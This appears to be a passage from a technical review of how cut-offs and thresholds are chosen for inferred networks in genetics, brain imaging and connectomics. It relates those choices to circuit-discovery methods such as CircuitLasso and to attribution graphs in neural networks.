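| GENIE3 | 0.1, 1 or 5 standard deviations | Gives a suitable number of edges |

The size of these numbers means little because the methods' weights are on different scales. NO-TEARS produces coefficients in a linear model, while DCDI learns a probability for each edge. Even for one method, the right cut-off varied widely. GENIE3 needed a cut-off of five standard deviations on a simulated network of 400 genes, but only 0.1 on simulated networks of 100 genes.

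Lin and colleagues chose those two values so that the number of predicted edges roughly matched the number of true ones. This makes the comparison fair, but it isn't possible when the true network is unknown. For real data, they chose cut-offs that gave GENIE3 and PerturbODE similar numbers of edges. Because the choice of cut-off strongly affected the other measures, their main results use the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all cut-offs.

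A stricter cut-off doesn't always improve precision. On real data for 223 genes, Lin and colleagues measured the false discovery rate at three cut-offs:

| Method | Loose | Medium | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerturbODE | 55.4% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| GENIE3 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
| DCDFG | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.7% |

The loose cut-offs kept roughly a third of the possible edges and the strict ones about 4%. For GENIE3 and DCDFG, deleting nearly nine-tenths of the kept edges hardly changed the share that were false. A cut-off can't make up for a score that barely separates true edges from false ones. The reported shares of false edges are doubtful, though, because for the same 223 genes the paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.02 for PerturbODE, which would mean an average precision of about 2%.

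Other settings come from practical limits. *TIGRESS*, which applies stability selection to regressions, used as many subsampling runs in its DREAM5 entry as one processor core could finish in two days.

Brugere, Gallagher and Berger-Wolf (2016), in *Network Structure Inference, A Survey*, found that researchers in many fields besides genetics tune their networks ad hoc because they have no ground truth. They routinely test how their conclusions depend on the settings of the later analysis, but seldom how they depend on the threshold that produced the network.

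Skok Gibbs's method, PMF-GRN, avoids setting everything by hand. It uses known edges as a starting point for the network, hides 20% of them, tries many settings and picks the ones that rank the hidden edges best. It then fits the final network with all the known edges. An analyst with a partial list of circuit edges could tune a scoring method in the same way, though any bias in the list would carry over.

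### Thresholds in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have tried more kinds of threshold than researchers in most fields. In a typical study, the nodes are brain regions and the edge weights are correlations between the regions' activity, as measured by a scanner. *Benchmarking Brain Connectivity Graph Inference* (Chevaux, Fahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes the common ways of turning these weights into a graph.

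The most common cut-off for brain networks is an absolute threshold, such as a correlation of 0.3, though researchers don't agree on the value. This threshold can mislead when researchers compare groups. Suppose each brain is divided into 51 regions, which makes 1,275 pairs. If a healthy person has 200 correlations above 0.3 and a patient has 100, measures such as the average number of steps between regions will differ just because one graph has twice as many edges.

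A proportional threshold, the percentage rule from earlier, avoids this. At 10%, both graphs have about 128 edges. But this hides that the patient's connections are weaker overall, and the patient's graph now includes 28 edges below 0.3, which are more likely to be noise. Analysts face the same choice when they compare attribution graphs for two prompts.

A percolation threshold is the highest cut-off that keeps the graph connected. If regions A, B and C have correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 with each other, but region D's strongest link is a correlation of 0.2 with C, the threshold has to drop to 0.2. One weakly connected region can therefore lower the threshold enough to keep many weak edges elsewhere. In a dense graph, the threshold instead removes most of the true edges, because a small share of them is enough to keep the graph connected.

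Other methods treat the weights as a mixture of two distributions, one for absent edges and one for real edges, and set the threshold using the distribution for absent edges. This resembles the empirical null that Wang used for the communication map.

Chevaux and colleagues used simulated data with known edges to test percolation, the graphical lasso, and significance tests with the Bonferroni correction. They generated 300 networks of 51 regions, varying the share of true edges and their average strength, and drew 100, 500 or 1,000 observations from each. Their benchmark included dense networks, unlike many earlier ones, because they doubt that brain networks are sparse.

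The best threshold depended on all three of these quantities. It moved towards zero as the number of observations grew, because chance correlations became smaller. With 100 observations, the correlation between two unrelated regions has a standard error of about 0.1, so values above 0.2 are common by chance. With 1,000 observations, the standard error is about 0.03. When the true edges were stronger, a wider range of thresholds worked well.

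With 100 observations, the graphical lasso did poorly on networks that weren't sparse. The Bonferroni tests found more of the true edges when those edges were stronger, regardless of the network's density. Both methods improved with more data. The percolation threshold barely improved, because it depends on the shape of the graph and not on how precise the correlations are.

### Counting synapses

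A connectome maps the individual neurons in a brain and the synapses that join them, so it has a more natural edge weight, the number of synapses between two neurons. For FlyWire, a connectome of an adult fruit fly, software detected the synapses in electron microscope images. Researchers who use it commonly count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, because smaller counts are more likely to come from detection errors.

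A minimum synapse count works well against errors that occur independently. If the software adds an average of 0.1 false synapses to each pair of neurons in this way, about 10% of unconnected pairs will have at least one, but only about one in 13 million will have five or more. But errors probably cluster where neurons run side by side, so the minimum is less reliable than this calculation suggests. A minimum count also deletes real connections with few synapses, and small neurons may lose a larger share of their connections than big ones.

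### Comparing an edge with its neighbours

The disparity filter addresses this last problem by judging each edge against the others at the same node. Its null hypothesis is that a node divides its total weight among its k edges at random, like a stick broken at k − 1 random points. The probability that a given edge gets at least a share p of the weight is then

(1 − p)^(k − 1).

For an edge with 40% of the weight at a node with ten edges, this probability is 0.6⁹, or about 0.01, so the edge is unusually strong for that node. At a node with only two edges, the probability for a 40% share is 0.6, so the edge is not unusual. The usual rule keeps an edge if it is significant at either of the two nodes it connects.

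The filter can keep a weaker edge and drop a stronger one, which an absolute threshold never does. Suppose two nodes have ten edges each, with total weights of 10 and 1,000. An edge of weight 4 at the first node has 40% of that node's weight and a probability of 0.01, while an edge of weight 20 at the second has only 2% and a probability of 0.83. Based on these nodes alone, the filter keeps the edge of weight 4 and drops the edge of weight 20.

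An analyst could apply this filter to the input shares in an attribution graph, but it might keep too many edges. Under its null hypothesis, which divides the weight at random, an edge with 1% of the input to a node with 1,000 incoming edges has a probability of about 0.00004. The inputs to a feature are normally very uneven, so many edges would pass the filter. The filter also ignores whether the target matters to the output, which the influence rule of Ameisen and colleagues takes into account.

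### What carries over to neural networks

Methods for removing indirect links make sense for graphs of total effects, such as the one Kendiukhov built for Geneformer. Here, the analyst can subtract the indirect effect instead of deleting the weakest edge. If effects are linear and the matrix T contains the total effect of one unit of each node on every other, the matrix of direct effects is

D = I − (I + T)⁻¹.

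This reverses the influence calculation for attribution graphs. If the total effects are 0.9 for A on B, 0.7 for B on C and 0.83 for A on C, then A's indirect effect on C through B is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which leaves a direct effect of 0.20. ARACNE's rule would delete the weakest edge, B–C, although B's direct effect on C is 0.7. The formula is only approximate in a real network because effects there are not linear.

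Attribution graphs already contain estimates of direct effects, so removing "indirect" edges from them would delete real ones. In the earlier example with the output L, the edges from A to L, B to L and A to B have weights of 3.0, −1.5 and 0.5, and all three are direct. Applying ARACNE's rule to their absolute values would delete the edge from A to B. This would happen constantly because feed-forward loops, an exception in ARACNE's theory, are normal in transformers.

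Cut-offs also serve a partly different purpose in biology. Biologists need them mainly because noisy measurements from a limited number of samples make absent edges look real. With enough data, they can lower the threshold towards zero. The effect of an ablation on one prompt has no measurement noise, so the analyst only has to decide how large an effect matters. Averaging over prompts reintroduces sampling error.

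The biggest advantage of neural networks over gene networks is that they allow nearly unlimited exact interventions. Biologists can switch off a gene, but the effect may be incomplete, other genes may respond, and it is difficult to hold one gene steady while changing another. In a neural network, an analyst can hold one component steady while changing another with a few lines of code, as in path patching. Many kinds of edges that no method could infer from gene data would therefore be easy to test in a neural network. The limits are computing time and the number of combinations to test.

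Combining rankings needs no changes to work with circuit methods, and it suits them because their scores have different units. An analyst could average each edge's rank under edge attribution patching, integrated gradients and a learned mask. The gain would probably be smaller than in DREAM5 if the methods all rely on gradients and use the same ablation, because their errors would then tend to be similar.

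### Sparse regression on circuits

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which analyses a language model without intervening on its components. It treats activations much as biologists treat gene expression levels. The method runs the model on a set of prompts, records each component's activations and averages them over the tokens. It then predicts each component from all the earlier ones using the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and draws an edge for each nonzero coefficient.

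When predictors are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso applies a threshold to the coefficients and shrinks the ones it keeps. If ordinary regression gives coefficients of 0.50, 0.12 and 0.03, and the penalty lowers each by 0.10, stopping at zero, the lasso gives 0.40, 0.02 and 0. When predictors are correlated, the lasso estimates their coefficients jointly, and if two components carry nearly the same signal, it may keep one and drop the other. Like ACDC, it can therefore lose one of two redundant edges.

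Unlike gene networks, neural networks have a known order of computation, so each component can be predicted using only earlier ones. This prevents loops in the inferred graph and avoids linking two independent causes merely because both affect a later component.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 16 small *InterpBench* models with known circuits, plus one trained to implement a circuit for the "Mary" and "John" task. They compared it with edge attribution patching and the integrated-gradient version. On the 16 small models, the averages were:

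| Method | True edges missed | False edges added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 2.23 | 0.85 | 51% | 30% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.65 | 0.54 | 85% | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 0.44 | 71% | 40% |

CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds across all 17 models, compared with 49.1 for integrated gradients and 33.7 for plain attribution patching. Yin and colleagues describe the results as "efficiency at parity of accuracy", since CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors per model and integrated gradients averaged 2.98. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso averaged 2.84 errors but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

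Counting errors makes the methods look better than they are. The 16 circuits have only 53 edges in total, so a method that returned no edges would average 3.31 errors per model. On the same models, CircuitLasso averaged 2.34 errors and plain attribution patching averaged 3.08, only slightly fewer than returning no edges. Precision and recall show a clearer difference between CircuitLasso and integrated gradients, but the gap in precision is partly due to how Yin and colleagues average it, because they count precision as zero for the three models where CircuitLasso found no edges. Pooling the edges from all 16 models gives both methods a precision of about 76%, with a recall of 43% for CircuitLasso and 50% for integrated gradients.

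The method was designed for SAE features, where testing each edge by intervention takes far more computation. Yin and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not, using 32,768 features per layer. To choose the penalty for the regression that predicts the label, they compared accuracy on test sentences:

| Penalty λ | Test accuracy | Test loss | Total size of coefficients |
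|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.10% | 0.998 | – |
| 0.00001 | 72.77% | 0.668 | 9,258 |
| 0.00005 | 72.48% | 0.557 | 1,899 |

A lasso penalty of 0.00001 was chosen because it gave the highest accuracy. But the next penalty's accuracy was only 0.29 percentage points lower, and it had a better test loss and reduced the total size of the coefficients about fivefold. Choosing by loss would have given a much sparser graph, so the lasso replaces an arbitrary choice of cut-off with an arbitrary choice of penalty.

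The chosen penalty didn't make the graph small enough to read either. About 14% of the coefficients were 0.41 or larger, which is roughly 4,600 features in the last layer alone. For their diagrams, Yin and colleagues picked four features that were easy to interpret and traced their strongest connections back through the layers.

Some of the resulting edges look like coincidences in the data. A feature for words ending in "-self" had a link to an earlier feature for hunger and thirst, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the two appearing in the same sentences, such as "He said that himself was hungry". Biologists have the same problem with genes whose activity rises and falls together, but it is much easier to check here because an analyst can suppress the hunger feature and see whether the "-self" feature changes.
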